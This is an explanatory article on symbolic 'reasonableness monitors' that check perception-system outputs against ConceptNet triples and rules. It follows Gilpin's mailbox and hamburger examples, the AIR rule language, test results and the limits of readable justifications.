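# Explaining the errors of perception systems with symbolic triples and readable justifications

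## What a perception system outputs and what can be explained about it

A perception system is software that turns images or sensor readings into labels, object positions or scene descriptions. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and photo-captioning programs all contain one. The classifier is the part that assigns a label, such as "pedestrian" or "traffic cone", to an input. It is now almost always a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that engineers fit to labelled examples. Some of its labels are wrong, and an engineer or accident investigator can learn very little from a wrong label alone.

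Since the late 2010s, a small body of research has tried to supply the reasons missing from perception systems' outputs. A separate program compares the label or caption with stored facts and rules about the everyday world, then outputs a verdict and its justification, meaning the facts and rules that support it. In *Reasonableness Monitors*, Gilpin (2018) wanted every part of a machine to be able to explain the behaviour of its neighbours, and took the lack of such an explanation as evidence that a part, or the communication between parts, had failed. These explanations are post hoc because they are generated after the output by a procedure that had no part in producing it. Even a sound justification may therefore not explain why the classifier produced the label.

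### One image, from pixels to caption

A car's front camera photographs a police horse at a traffic light, with the low sun casting the shadow of some railings across its flank. The computer receives the photograph as a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers (red, green and blue), so an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains about 2.8 million numbers. The network combines neighbouring numbers into edges, and edges into textures and shapes. In *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision*, a survey of the field, Mahmud, Barua and colleagues (2026) stress that a conventional network relies only on such patterns. In one of their examples, a horse on a ranch has some zebra stripes on its face, and a model may well label it "zebra" if it ignores the other horses around it.

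At the far end of the network there is one raw number for each label the classifier can give. Most classifiers convert these into confidence scores with the softmax function,

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))],

where z(i) is the raw number for label i and n is the number of labels. Suppose the animal at the lights gets 4 for "zebra", 2 for "horse" and 1 for "dog", and there are no other labels. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the scores come out at about 84%, 11% and 4%. The system reports "zebra, 84%".

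The three scores divide 100% among a fixed list of labels, so they would still add up to 100% if the animal were a llama, which is not on the list. The 84% for "zebra" should therefore not be read as the chance that the animal is a zebra. Finding out how often such an output is right requires checking a large number of them against the truth. Aréchiga, DeCastro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Better AI through Logical Scaffolding* that slight changes to an input can even produce wrong labels with high confidence.

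An object detector also draws a box around the animal, usually defined by four numbers: the two coordinates of one corner, the width and the height. Engineers grade a box by its intersection over union, which is the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes measure 100 by 200 pixels and the detector's box is 50 pixels too far to the left, they share 10,000 of the 30,000 pixels they cover, so the intersection over union is one third. Finally, a captioning program writes a sentence such as "a zebra waiting at a traffic light".

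An error can enter at any of these steps. Glare can wash out the pixels, a misplaced box can cut the horse in half, and a captioning program can identify every object correctly but report a false relation between them. An error can also come from how the program was developed. Aréchiga and colleagues point out that nobody writes a formal specification of what a vision program should do. Engineers instead supply a training set and a test set, and situations that are rare in the training set may be common on the road. If every striped animal in the training photographs was a zebra, the photographs gave the fitting procedure no basis for separating stripes from zebras.

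Not every error matters. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) follows software engineers in defining an error as an incorrect internal state and a failure as outward misbehaviour with consequences. If the car labels a horse a "zebra" but brakes exactly as it would have for a horse, the wrong label is an error but not a failure.

### Triples, rules and forward chaining

Before a program can compare the caption with everyday knowledge, it needs both in the same form. The usual choice is the triple, a statement of the form (subject, relation, object). The caption yields two:

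- (animal-1, IsA, zebra)
- (animal-1, AtLocation, city street)

The triple does not include the 84%, because a plain triple has only three places and none of them is for a score. Gilpin stored the output of perception in the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a web standard for triples, and notes as a drawback that one triple cannot refer to another. With such a reference, a second triple could record that the classifier gave the first one 84%.

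A knowledge base is a stored collection of triples about the world, which programs can query. An ontology is a stricter kind of knowledge base: it fixes a hierarchy of categories and the relations allowed between them, so that, for instance, every zebra is an animal, every animal is a physical thing, and only a physical thing can have a location. For the present example one stored triple is enough:

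- (zebra, IsA, wild animal)

A rule has the form "if these triples hold, then so does this one", where letters stand for any names that fit. One such rule is "if (x, IsA, k) and (k, IsA, wild animal) and (x, AtLocation, city street), then (x, HasVerdict, unreasonable)".

Forward chaining means applying the rules to the known facts until nothing new follows. On the first pass, the program finds that x = animal-1 and k = zebra satisfy all three conditions, so it adds a fourth triple, (animal-1, HasVerdict, unreasonable). On the second pass, the same match yields only that triple again, so the program stops. The program always stops if the rules introduce no new names, because n names and r relations allow at most n × r × n different triples, and every pass but the last adds at least one.

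The three triples and the rule that lead to the conclusion also serve as its justification. In English, a zebra is a wild animal and wild animals do not belong in city streets, so the report is unreasonable. Such a rule can be crude. This one would also reject every correctly labelled pigeon in a city street, so its author would have to add exceptions, and would presumably have to keep adding them.

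### ConceptNet

Entering everyday knowledge by hand is laborious, so several of the systems considered later take it from ConceptNet, a free network of general knowledge. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 8 million nodes, which are words and phrases, and over 21 million edges between them. Each edge is in effect a triple with a weight, such as (dog, HasA, tail). A core set of 36 relations includes IsA, PartOf, UsedFor, CapableOf and AtLocation.

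The size is a little misleading because Wiktionary, the crowd-sourced dictionary, accounts for 18.1 million of the edges and most of the vocabulary in other languages. The remaining edges, roughly 3 million, come from all the other sources together, including Open Mind Common Sense, a project in which volunteers typed in obvious facts, and online games that collect such facts from players. Speer and colleagues credit these two sources with much of the network's character and with the kind of facts needed to check a street scene, such as that a wheel is part of a car and that a car is used for driving.

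A node in ConceptNet normally stands for a word in all its meanings. "Lead" the metal and "lead" the dog's leash share a node, which makes it easy to extract facts from ordinary text but also easy to confuse facts about different meanings. Speer (2021) reports on the project's blog that versions from 5.7 onwards separate word senses more finely where the original source does, but that much of the data is still ambiguous words. Version 5.8, released in May 2020, filtered out more of the offensive and obsolete senses that had come from Wiktionary. Edges have no context, so they cannot carry the warning that a dictionary can print beside such a word.

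Other faults concern the relations. *ACCORD* (2024), which presents a reasoning test for language models, cites a pair of entries in which playing lacrosse causes fun while playing tennis is used for fun. Either entry is fine by itself, but a rule that looks for causes of fun will find lacrosse and miss tennis. False entries do more damage. Gilpin found both (hamburger, IsA, food) and the false triple (food, IsA, animal) in the network. Given the rule that IsA is transitive, forward chaining validly derives (hamburger, IsA, animal) from these two triples. One of Gilpin's monitors therefore classified a hamburger crossing the street as reasonable.

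*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) describes ConceptNet's triple format as awkward, or not expressive enough, for general knowledge. Its example of knowledge that needs a more expressive format is a drug that raises or lowers the activity of a gene depending on the context. A simpler statement, "wild animals keep out of city streets, apart from the small ones and the escaped ones", poses the same problem. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Cyc, begun in 1984, states common sense in a much richer logic, but most of it is proprietary and the open version holds only a small fraction. Wikidata is open, but it mainly relates particular people, places and organisations to one another.

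Fixed knowledge bases are rather old-fashioned in computer vision. Mahmud and colleagues date reliance on them to before 2019. They say that since about 2022 the leading models have learned common sense implicitly during training, which makes them somewhat harder to interpret and control. Stored triples still have the advantage that a person can look them up. Anyone who wants to know why the hamburger passed can find (food, IsA, animal) and delete it, whereas a neural network has no comparable entry to delete.

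### Four questions about a wrong label

With the "zebra" at the traffic light one can ask four different things:

1. Is the label incorrect?
2. Is it unreasonable?
3. Which component failed?
4. What made the classifier choose it?

A label is correct if it is true of the scene that the sensors recorded. Checking this requires the scene itself, a person who looks at the photograph, or at least another sensor. A label is reasonable if it is consistent with the monitor's rules and knowledge, so checking this requires only the output and the knowledge base. Reasonableness is useful because a program can check it in real time on the road, without a person to supply the correct answer. However, a label can have either property without the other.

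Suppose a caption reads "a dog on a sofa" and the image shows a cat on a sofa. Dogs do lie on sofas, so no sensible rule would reject the caption, which is reasonable but incorrect. Gilpin expected many such errors from real captioning software, which often describes a sensible scene that isn't the one in the picture. Suppose instead that a zebra has escaped from the zoo and is standing at the traffic light. "A zebra waiting at a traffic light" is then correct, but the monitor still labels it unreasonable, using the same three triples and the same rule as before. The shadowed horse and the escaped zebra give the monitor identical input, so better reasoning could not make it treat them differently.

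Aréchiga and colleagues propose checking a program against simple conditions that would hold if it worked properly, for instance that an object's label should not change from one video frame to the next. Such a condition is necessary for correct behaviour but not sufficient, so a wrong output can still satisfy it, as in the dog example. In the zebra example a correct output is rejected, which could not happen if the condition were strictly necessary. Common-sense rules are mostly generalisations with exceptions, so breaking one is only evidence of a mistake. That evidence is stronger when exceptions are rarer relative to the classifier's errors.

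Common sense can be used to correct the label instead of commenting on it. Mahmud and colleagues express this as P(Y | X, K) = P(Y | X) × P(Y | K), where Y is the label, X the image and K the background knowledge (the products must be rescaled to sum to one). In the example, the image alone makes "zebra" about 7.4 times as likely as "horse". If horses are a hundred times as common as zebras in city streets, the product makes "horse" between 13 and 14 times as likely as "zebra". This corrects the label of the police horse but mislabels the escaped zebra as a horse. A post hoc verdict based on the same knowledge is also wrong about the escaped zebra, but it keeps the original label alongside the objection so that a person can compare them.

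A diagnosis states which component failed and how. In the police horse example, the classifier failed, while the camera delivered a fair image, the box was in the right place, and the captioning program passed on the label it received. The verdict "unreasonable" doesn't identify which component failed or how, because it would have been the same if the classifier had output "horse" and the captioning program had written "zebra".

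Explaining why the classifier chose the label means identifying causes inside the network. The shadow of the railings is an obvious possible cause, but this remains a guess until someone removes the stripes from the photograph and runs the classifier again. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually caused the output, which takes separate tests to establish, and convincing if people find it persuasive. "Zebras are wild animals" may be a convincing objection to the label, but it doesn't explain how the classifier produced it, because the classifier used neither the triple nor the rule.

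### Model-based diagnosis and recorded reasons

Engineers were developing methods for finding faulty components long before anyone applied them to neural networks. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) presents one of the classic methods, model-based diagnosis, in which a program compares what a device does with what a model of its parts predicts. The standard example is a small circuit with three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, which compute 3 × 2, 2 × 3 and 2 × 3, so each should output 6. Adder A1 sums the outputs of M1 and M2, and adder A2 sums those of M2 and M3, so both should output 12. A technician measures 10 at A1 and 12 at A2.

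The mismatch at A1 is a symptom. The prediction of 12 there relied on A1, M1 and M2, so at least one of them must be faulty. Such a set is called a conflict. The output of 12 at A2 looks correct but leads to a second conflict. If A1 and M1 work, a sum of 10 at A1 means that M2 put out 4. If M3 and A2 also work, A2 should then have put out 10, so A1, A2, M1 and M3 cannot all be working. A candidate is a set of faulty parts that explains all the observations, so it must share at least one member with every conflict. Of the 32 possible combinations of working and broken parts, four are minimal candidates: A1 alone, M1 alone, A2 with M2, and M2 with M3. The best next step is to measure the output of M1, because this distinguishes between the two single faults, which are the most likely candidates.

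To do this efficiently, the program uses an assumption-based truth maintenance system, which stores each belief with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. The prediction "12 at A1" is stored with the assumptions "A1, M1 and M2 work", and when the measurement contradicts the prediction, those assumptions are the conflict. The rule language that Gilpin used for a later version of the monitors comes from the same tradition. Its reasoner records what each conclusion depends on, and the system generates the explanation for the user from that record.

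The method of de Kleer and Williams needs a model of how each part behaves when it works, but no catalogue of possible faults. That model is one line of arithmetic for a multiplier, but nobody has one for a classifier, because engineers could not write a formal definition of what a zebra looks like in pixels and used training data instead. One response is to diagnose faults at the level of the whole system. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) represents the diagnostic information about a perception system as a graph and gives algorithms that use it to detect and identify faults. Gilpin's reasonableness monitor instead examines only the network's output, because diagnosis requires access to the mechanism and knowledge of it, and the network may be uninterpretable or a trade secret.

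## Judging a scene description: can a mailbox cross the street?

The monitor that Gilpin built in 2018 with Jamie Macbeth and Evelyn Florentine takes a short description of a scene, such as "a mailbox crosses the street", and outputs "reasonable" or "unreasonable" and an explanation. The program parses the sentence, assigns the verb to one of a few basic acts, sorts the actor and the object into broad categories, and checks whether things in those categories can play those roles in that act.

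### From a sentence to a basic act

The description must contain at least a subject and a verb. NLTK, a Python toolkit for processing language, tags each word with its part of speech, and a few patterns then group the tags into phrases. A noun phrase consists of an optional article, any adjectives and a noun, and a prepositional phrase consists of a preposition followed by a noun phrase. The example splits into a subject ("a mailbox"), a verb ("crosses") and a noun phrase after the verb ("the street").

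English has thousands of verbs, far too many for each to have its own rules. Gilpin therefore turned to Conceptual Dependency, a theory from the early 1970s in which the AI researcher Roger Schank represented the meaning of sentences with a small set of primitive acts that do not depend on any particular language. The slides for Gilpin's thesis defence list eleven of them. Some are mental, such as MBUILD, the forming of a new thought, and Gilpin left these out because captions mostly describe visible actions. Six physical acts remain:

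- PTRANS: a thing changes its location.
- MOVE: a thing moves a part of its own body.
- PROPEL: a thing strikes another thing or applies a force to it.
- INGEST: a thing goes from the outside to the inside of another.
- EXPEL: a thing goes from the inside to the outside of another.
- GRASP: a thing takes hold of another or becomes attached to it.

Each act has an actor, which causes it, and an object, which it happens to. Every act except GRASP also has a direction. The actor and the object can be the same thing. In the slides' diagram for "a woman crossing the street", the woman is both, since she moves herself, and the street is the direction.

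To find the right act, the program reduces "crosses" to "cross" and searches ConceptNet for a chain of IsA links from "cross" to an anchor word, a word Gilpin picked to stand for an act. "Grasp" and "grab" stand for GRASP, "propel" and "hit" for PROPEL, and "expel" for EXPEL. INGEST has "eat" and "drink" as well as "ingest", because "ingest" has very few links. If the search reaches several anchor words, the program uses the one with the shortest chain. Gilpin could not find anchor words that separate PTRANS from MOVE, so she merged the two under the name MOVE, with the anchor words "move", "action" and "go".

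"Action" is a very broad anchor word, since most verbs name an action. If ConceptNet links "stand" to "action" and to no nearer anchor word, the monitor will treat "a mailbox stands on the corner" as a case of MOVE and reject it because mailboxes cannot move. Another long-standing problem is that a single node covers every meaning of a word: "cross" can mean to go across, a wooden object, or annoyed. Gilpin also lists as a concern that ConceptNet's nodes are words and phrases of ordinary language, whereas Schank meant his acts to lie underneath language.

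Some verbs need more than one act. In "Lisa kicked the ball", Lisa applies a force to the ball (PROPEL) and the ball then moves (MOVE). The program cannot derive this combination, so Gilpin entered it by hand for selected verbs. This makes the explanation longer but does not change the verdict. Macbeth has since returned to the problem in *Novel Primitive Decompositions for Real-World Physical Reasoning* (Zhou, Duah and Macbeth, 2022), which uses complex combinations of primitives to represent language, in the hope of helping machines learn it as they explore the world.

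### Who can do what to what

The program next runs the same kind of search on the nouns. Gilpin chose six anchor words with street scenes in mind: person, animal, plant, object, vehicle and weather. Each is broad enough to cover many things, but narrow enough that its members can do roughly the same things. Her constraints on the two roles, rearranged by act, are as follows:

| Act | Possible actors | Possible objects |
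|---|---|---|
| MOVE | person, animal, vehicle | person, animal, plant, object, vehicle |
| PROPEL | person, animal, vehicle, weather | person, animal, plant, object, vehicle |
| INGEST | person, animal, vehicle | animal, plant, object |
| GRASP | person, animal, vehicle, object | person, animal, plant, object |
| EXPEL | person, animal, vehicle | none |

Gilpin's own table has two further categories, places and "confusion". Places can fill neither role. Confusion can be the actor in PROPEL, though it is unclear why. Vehicles count as actors because she assumes that a person is driving them. Objects can act only in GRASP, presumably because that act includes becoming attached, as a sticker does to a wall.

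A description is reasonable only if the actor and the object both link to a category that the act permits. The slides give a version of the MOVE rule in triples: if (x, HasProperty, animate) and (x, LocatedNear, y), then it is reasonable that x moves to y. A longer description is reasonable if each of its parts is reasonable.

Taken literally, these constraints produce some odd results. No category can be the object of EXPEL, so "a car expels smoke" fails. "A shark eats a swimmer" also fails, because a person cannot be the object of INGEST. But "a car eats a sandwich" passes if the search classifies the sandwich as an "object", because "eat" is an anchor word for INGEST, the same act that covers a car taking in fuel or passengers. Gilpin mentions a further rule that food and drink must enter through the actor's mouth or stomach. That rule would reject the sentence about the car, provided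 the knowledge base also recorded that cars have neither.

### A mailbox, a hurricane and the wind

For "a mailbox crosses the street", the search leads from "cross" to MOVE and from "mailbox" to "object". A mailbox could be the object of MOVE, since a person can carry one across a street. But here it is also the actor, which must be a person, an animal or a vehicle, so the monitor labels the description "unreasonable".

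If the sentence ends with "in a hurricane", the parser stores the prepositional phrase as context. When a description fails, the monitor checks whether the context could make it reasonable. Gilpin entered a few extreme conditions by hand (hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods), so this step does not depend on ConceptNet. A hurricane can move things by force, so the act changes from MOVE to PROPEL, and the verdict changes to "reasonable". According to the table above, this works only if the roles change too, because weather can be the actor in PROPEL but an object can only be the thing pushed.

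The monitor accepts the moving mailbox only if the caption mentions the hurricane. If the caption of a storm photograph reads only "a mailbox crosses the street", the monitor rejects it even though it is correct, just as the rule about wild animals rejected the escaped zebra.

In "a man pushes the wind", the monitor maps the verb to PROPEL and accepts the man as the actor because he is a person. PROPEL allows the object to be a person, an animal, a plant, an object or a vehicle. Gilpin reports that ConceptNet has no link from "wind" to any of these, so the monitor outputs "unreasonable". Most people would agree, but the absence of a link is weaker evidence than the monitor had against the mailbox, which it found linked to a category that MOVE rules out for actors.

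### One hundred descriptions

To test the monitor, Gilpin wrote 100 descriptions, 50 reasonable and 50 unreasonable, drawing on interviews with potential customers. In *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, Gilpin and Kagal (2019) report that a later version of the monitor, which stores its data in RDF and its constraints in a web rule language, judged 82% of them correctly. Always answering "reasonable" would have scored 50%.

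Gilpin's thesis sorts the 18 errors by direction and by cause, which gives this picture:

| Gilpin's label | Monitor: reasonable | Monitor: unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable (50) | 40 | 10 |
| Unreasonable (50) | 8 | 42 |

ConceptNet caused 14 of the errors, eight of them rejections of reasonable descriptions and six acceptances of unreasonable ones. The parser caused the other four, two of each kind. Better parsing would therefore have raised the score to 86% at most, while a perfect knowledge base might have raised it to 96%.

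The test was small and rather uniform. According to Gilpin's slides, the 100 descriptions average 4.47 words, only 23 have a prepositional phrase, and the set uses just 57 different words, including 14 verbs and 35 nouns. Each word appears about eight times on average, so a single good or bad link in ConceptNet can affect several answers. Even if the descriptions were a random sample, 82 right answers out of 100 would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 73% to 88%. The same person also wrote the descriptions, labelled them and chose the anchor words, so the 82% mainly measures how well the program reproduces its author's idea of what is reasonable.

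Half the descriptions in the test were unreasonable, and the monitor would be much less useful where unreasonable descriptions are rare. Suppose a captioning program produces 10,000 captions, of which 100 are unreasonable, and the monitor makes errors at the same rates as in the test. It would catch 84 of the 100, but it would also reject a fifth of the 9,900 reasonable captions, producing 1,980 false alarms. Only about 4% of its alarms would be correct, and people would soon stop acting on them.

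### How a hamburger became an animal

Gilpin prints one failure in full, in which the system accepts a description of a hamburger crossing the street because ConceptNet classifies food under animals. "Cross" again leads to MOVE, which allows animals as actors, so the explanation begins, "A hamburger is an animal that can move on its own."

Gilpin comments that the verdict is wrong although the reasoning is sound. A logician would call the reasoning valid, because the conclusion follows from the premises, but not sound, because the premise (food, IsA, animal) is false. The program carried out every step correctly, so nothing in its procedure could have revealed the mistake.

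One false link of this kind makes everything that ConceptNet classifies as food count as an animal, so soup would also be judged able to cross the street. Longer chains are also more likely to contain a false link. If 95% of IsA links were true and the false ones were scattered at random, all the links would be true in about 90% of two-link chains, but in only about 81% of four-link chains.

Deleting (food, IsA, animal) is the obvious repair, but it could make reasonable descriptions fail. In "a man eats a hamburger", the object of INGEST must be an animal, a plant or an object. If the false link is the only route from "hamburger" to any of these, the description passes only because of the error and will fail once the link is deleted. After the deletion, it therefore makes sense to rerun the whole test set, and probably to add (food, IsA, object).

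The program can also assign a false category without searching ConceptNet. In the code that Gilpin prints in an appendix, it first checks whether the noun phrase contains an anchor word, and if so it skips the search. This saves time with "a wild animal", but it would also classify "a stuffed animal" as an animal that can cross the street unaided.

### When the knowledge base has no answer

The hamburger passed because ConceptNet contained something false. The opposite fault, a true fact that ConceptNet lacks, is probably more common and harder to notice. For example, if ConceptNet has no IsA link for "robotaxi", the monitor checks "a robotaxi crosses the junction" and finds no route to person, animal or vehicle. The rule in the thesis treats the absence of a link to any permitted category as a contradiction, so the verdict is "unreasonable", the same as for the mailbox, even though the sentence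 may be accurate.

Logicians call this a closed-world assumption, meaning that anything missing from the knowledge base counts as false. The assumption works for records that are meant to be complete, such as a railway timetable, but it suits ConceptNet badly because volunteers and games supplied much of its everyday knowledge and nobody claimed that the result was complete. Gilpin's principle that a missing explanation is evidence of a failed part therefore needs qualifying, because the failed part may be the monitor's own knowledge base. The test results fit this, since a missing link is enough to cause a rejection, and ConceptNet was responsible for eight of the monitor's ten rejections of reasonable descriptions.

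A third verdict, "unknown", would help. The monitor could output "unreasonable" when it finds a category that the act excludes, and "unknown" when it finds no category at all. The mailbox would then get "unreasonable" and the robotaxi would get "unknown", as would the wind unless ConceptNet linked it to weather. An engineer could treat each "unknown" as a sign that the knowledge base needs a new entry, rather than as evidence of a camera error.

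The code in Gilpin's appendix handles the gap differently. If the search never finds a link, a fallback assigns the word to a default category and records "Default anchor point" as the reason. If that category is "object", as a comment in the code suggests, the effect depends on the word's role in the sentence. An unknown actor still fails in every act except GRASP, so the description of the robotaxi is still judged unreasonable. An unknown object passes in every act except EXPEL, so a description of the man pushing the wind is now judged reasonable. Missing links can therefore cause both false alarms and missed errors. The recorded reason does show that the category was a default, so a user who saw it would know not to put much weight on the verdict.

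Gilpin considers the yes-or-no verdict a simplification and writes that reasonableness should be a score. She was experimenting with GloVe, a method that represents words as lists of numbers so a program can measure the distance between them. A score would allow verdicts between yes and no, but a low score could still mean either that the scene is absurd or that the data on it are poor.

*CSK-Detector* (Chernyavsky, Varde and Razniewski, 2022) sorts photographs of homes by the chores that a household robot might do there. A detector finds the objects, and a knowledge base named Dice supplies scores between 0 and 1 for how plausible or typical each object is in a place such as a kitchen. The system reached 91.25% accuracy on a collection built around 2,140 property photographs, close to the 92.01% of the best neural network in the comparison. Chernyavsky and colleagues attribute one misclassified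 laundry picture to the small amount of data on laundry in Dice, and a misclassified picture in the vacuuming category to the detector, which mistook something else for a carpet. Dice's scores can also be strange. In the published sample, a refrigerator has a typicality of 0.03 for a kitchen, and a countertop 0.48. Later researchers have put questions about plausibility and typicality to language models, which can answer about almost any word but are not always correct.

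### Captions from a real camera

All 100 test descriptions came from a person. Gilpin did not test the monitor on machine-generated captions of photographs. Many of those would be reasonable but incorrect, like the one that put a dog on the sofa instead of a cat. In *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, Gilpin (2019) says that checking a caption against its photograph would be much harder than enforcing common-sense rules.

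Captions also tend to be structured differently from the test sentences. The thesis includes a parse of a real caption, "A man looks at his cellphone while standing next to a motorcycle". It has twelve words and two verbs, neither of which fits the five acts well. Looking falls under ATTEND, a Schank primitive that the monitor does not use, and standing is hardly an act. The caption "a dog on a sofa" has no verb, so it is not valid input.

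The constraints mention only a noun's category, so two nouns in the same category always get the same verdict, and no improvement to ConceptNet would change that. "A zebra crosses the street" passes just as "a horse crosses the street" does, because both are animals and animals can move. To flag the zebra, the monitor would need a separate rule about where wild animals live. It can detect a wrong label only if the right and wrong labels belong to different categories and the constraints on the act treat those categories differently. For example, if a car's camera system mislabels a pedestrian as a mailbox, "a mailbox crosses the street" fails and raises a useful alarm, but if it mislabels the pedestrian as a dog, the description passes because animals can also move.

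## Turning rules and triples into a readable justification

The 2018 monitor judged only short scene descriptions, because its rules and categories were specific to them. Checking anything else, such as a self-driving car's plans, would have required another monitor. In 2019 Gilpin, partly with her thesis supervisor Lalana Kagal, rebuilt it so that a new application needs only new data and new rules. Gilpin and Kagal chose web standards for the data and rules so that other people could share and extend both.

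In the new version, a parser turns the output of the monitored system into a log of RDF triples. A reasoner, a program that applies rules to triples, then derives a verdict and records the steps it took. Finally, a Python script turns this record into English.

### The log of a wall crossing the street

One of Gilpin's examples is "a wall crossing the street". The log in Gilpin's workshop paper has eight triples, given here without the prefixes that RDF puts before names:

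- (my_actor, type, Subject)
- (my_actor, phrase, "a wall")
- (my_object, type, Object)
- (my_object, phrase, "the street")
- (move, type, Move)
- (move, actor, my_actor)
- (move, object, my_object)
- (move, verb, "cross")

The first four triples describe the two noun phrases, and the rest describe the act. If every description uses these names, a log can hold only one description at a time. Adding "a woman crossing the street" to the same log would give my_actor two phrases, "a wall" and "a woman", with no way to tell which is crossing.

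The street is oddly listed as the object of the act, presumably because it is the grammatical object of "cross". In Schank's scheme it would be the direction. Gilpin's constraints bar places from the object role, so, taken literally, they would reject any description of someone crossing a street that ConceptNet classifies as a place.

The eight triples contain no information about whether walls can walk. According to Gilpin, the log should also contain relevant facts from the common-sense database. The fact needed here is (my_actor, IsA, object), which has to come from the search through ConceptNet. A log for a vehicle plan also needs the car's previous state and its next intended state, along with traffic lights, pedestrians and other surroundings that affect what the car may do.

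### AIR and its recorded derivations

Gilpin writes the rules in AIR, a language from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. She expands the name as "AMORD In RDF", after a 1978 problem solver that tracked what each conclusion depended on. *Analyzing the AIR Language* (Hendler, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2010) expands it as "Accountability In RDF". Gerald Sussman, one of AMORD's five authors, supervised Gilpin's thesis with Kagal, who had worked on AIR.

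AIR was originally a language for policies, which is why its rules conclude that something is "compliant" or "non-compliant". In *AIR*, a talk about the language, Jacobi argues that people who run a policy need explanations to confirm that the policy is correct and that its results are what they expected. People who run a monitor need explanations of its rules for the same reasons.

Each AIR rule has a pattern of triples and one or two actions. The "then" action runs if the pattern matches the data, and the "else" action runs if it does not. According to the MIT CSAIL user guide, the reasoner attaches the rule's identifier and the matched pattern to every action it takes. The rule's author can also supply an English description for use in the explanation.

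Gilpin does not print an AIR version of the MOVE rule, but its basic form might have the pattern "x is the actor of a move, and x is a person, an animal or a vehicle", with "reasonable" under "then" and "unreasonable" under "else". The wall is the actor of a move, but no triple puts it in any of the three categories, so the pattern fails. The "else" action then runs, and the reasoner records which rule was responsible.

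An "else" action of this kind builds the closed-world assumption into the rule. It also leaves a reviewer less to check, because a failed match has no facts that satisfied the pattern for the reviewer to look up.

The explanation also doesn't have to include everything the reasoner did. AIR has "hidden rules", whose actions do not appear in explanations. The specification, MIT CSAIL's *AIR Policy Language* (2008), also lets rule writers write a justification by hand, which changes the recorded dependencies. Both features can spare readers tedious steps, but a reviewer who wants the whole derivation has to look at the rules too.

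### From the record to a sentence

Gilpin prints no finished sentence for the wall, but does print one for a laptop, which begins "A laptop is an object that cannot move on its own." It concludes that it is unreasonable for a laptop to move without context. The explanation of the hamburger in the earlier monitor had the same form. On that pattern, the sentence for the wall would be:

*A wall is an object that cannot move on its own. So it is unreasonable for a wall to cross the street.*

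The words have different origins, which can be reconstructed roughly as follows:

| Words | Probable origin |
|---|---|
| wall; cross the street | the log, and so the original description |
| object | the category found in ConceptNet |
| cannot move on its own | the description attached to the MOVE rule |
| unreasonable | the verdict that the rule asserts |
| A … is an … that …; So it is … for a … to … | the template |

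This helps when the sentence is wrong. If the photograph shows a van, the description is wrong. If "object" is the wrong category, ConceptNet needs correcting, and if walls of this kind can move (a sliding partition, say), the rule needs an exception. However, the template produces equally fluent sentences from correct and incorrect inputs, so readers can't tell from the style which part to doubt.

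Besides filling in blanks, the script sometimes has to combine rules. In Gilpin's example, the pedestrian rule has the description "Pedestrian detected." The script combines this with other rules that fired, such as one against sudden stops at high speed, and produces "Since there is a pedestrian in the road, move is unreasonable." The word "move" is evidently the name of the act, inserted without adjusting the grammar.

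A bigger problem is that the sentence leaves out the speed rule. When a fast car has a pedestrian ahead, driving on breaks the rule given in the sentence, but braking hard breaks the speed rule. A reader would not learn that the car had no option that satisfied both. Gilpin and Kagal pair each sentence with a report of all the rules that fired, which is more informative than the sentence in a case like this.

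### How convincing people found the sentences

Gilpin recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to rate 40 explanations from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). Half of the explanations concerned vehicle plans and half concerned scene descriptions. Overall, 20 gave a verdict of "reasonable" and 20 gave a verdict of "unreasonable". The mean rating was 3.94, and the average for each of the four groups was above 3.5.

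Explanations of reasonable things scored slightly higher than explanations of unreasonable ones, and scene descriptions scored slightly higher than vehicle plans. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both may be due to chance. Gilpin suggests that they arose because people favour positive examples and know less about the rules for vehicles.

The study had no comparison group, so the same people might have given 3.9 to a verdict with no explanation, or to a fluent explanation with a false premise. Gilpin wanted the explanations to be "useful", but the raters judged whether they were convincing. They didn't have to use an explanation to decide whether a label was correct or to find a faulty component, which is how later debugging studies test usefulness.

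One of the sample explanations sounds convincing even though its conclusion does not follow from the reason given. The explanation is that a yellow light means "stop if safe", that this is inconsistent with going, and that it is therefore unreasonable for the vehicle to go. But a driver told to stop if it is safe may continue when stopping would be dangerous, for instance with a lorry close behind. The conclusion is still right for many yellow lights, and a rater who skimmed the explanation could well have given it a 4.

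### The pedestrian rule, printed twice

The raters saw finished sentences, not the rules behind them. Anyone who reads the rules can find errors that the sentences would hide, and Gilpin's own publications contain a good example. The rule about pedestrians appears in the 2019 workshop paper and, in a different form, in the main text of the 2020 thesis:

| | Workshop paper, 2019 | Thesis, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
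| Pattern | a pedestrian is in the path of the car | an event is of type V and in the path of V |
| If it matches | "Pedestrian detected"; the car does not comply | "There is a pedestrian"; the event complies |
| If it does not match | "No obstructions"; the car complies | "There is not a pedestrian"; the event does not comply |

The thesis version reverses the verdicts, so a pedestrian in the way satisfies the safe-driving policy and an empty road violates it, although a comment in the rule gives its purpose as keeping pedestrians safe. The pattern doesn't mention a pedestrian. Gilpin also reprints the 2019 version in an appendix to the thesis.

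This is almost certainly a slip in preparing the listing. The thesis version misspells the name of AIR's rule type, and a misplaced full stop separates the "else" branch from the rest, so the reasoner probably could not have run it. With those two mistakes corrected, it would have run and produced a valid derivation and a complete record, and the script might have written that moving was reasonable since there was a pedestrian in the road.

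A person who has never seen AIR can find this mistake in a minute, because "There is a pedestrian" appears right next to "compliant". But a readable justification helps only if someone reads it, and this mistake remained in the final thesis.

The pattern in the 2019 version includes nothing about what the car is doing, so a car that has stopped for a pedestrian fails just like one that drives on. Yet waiting for a pedestrian is reasonable according to one of Gilpin's printed explanations. The rules behind that explanation must have differed from the printed rule, or something else must have overridden it.

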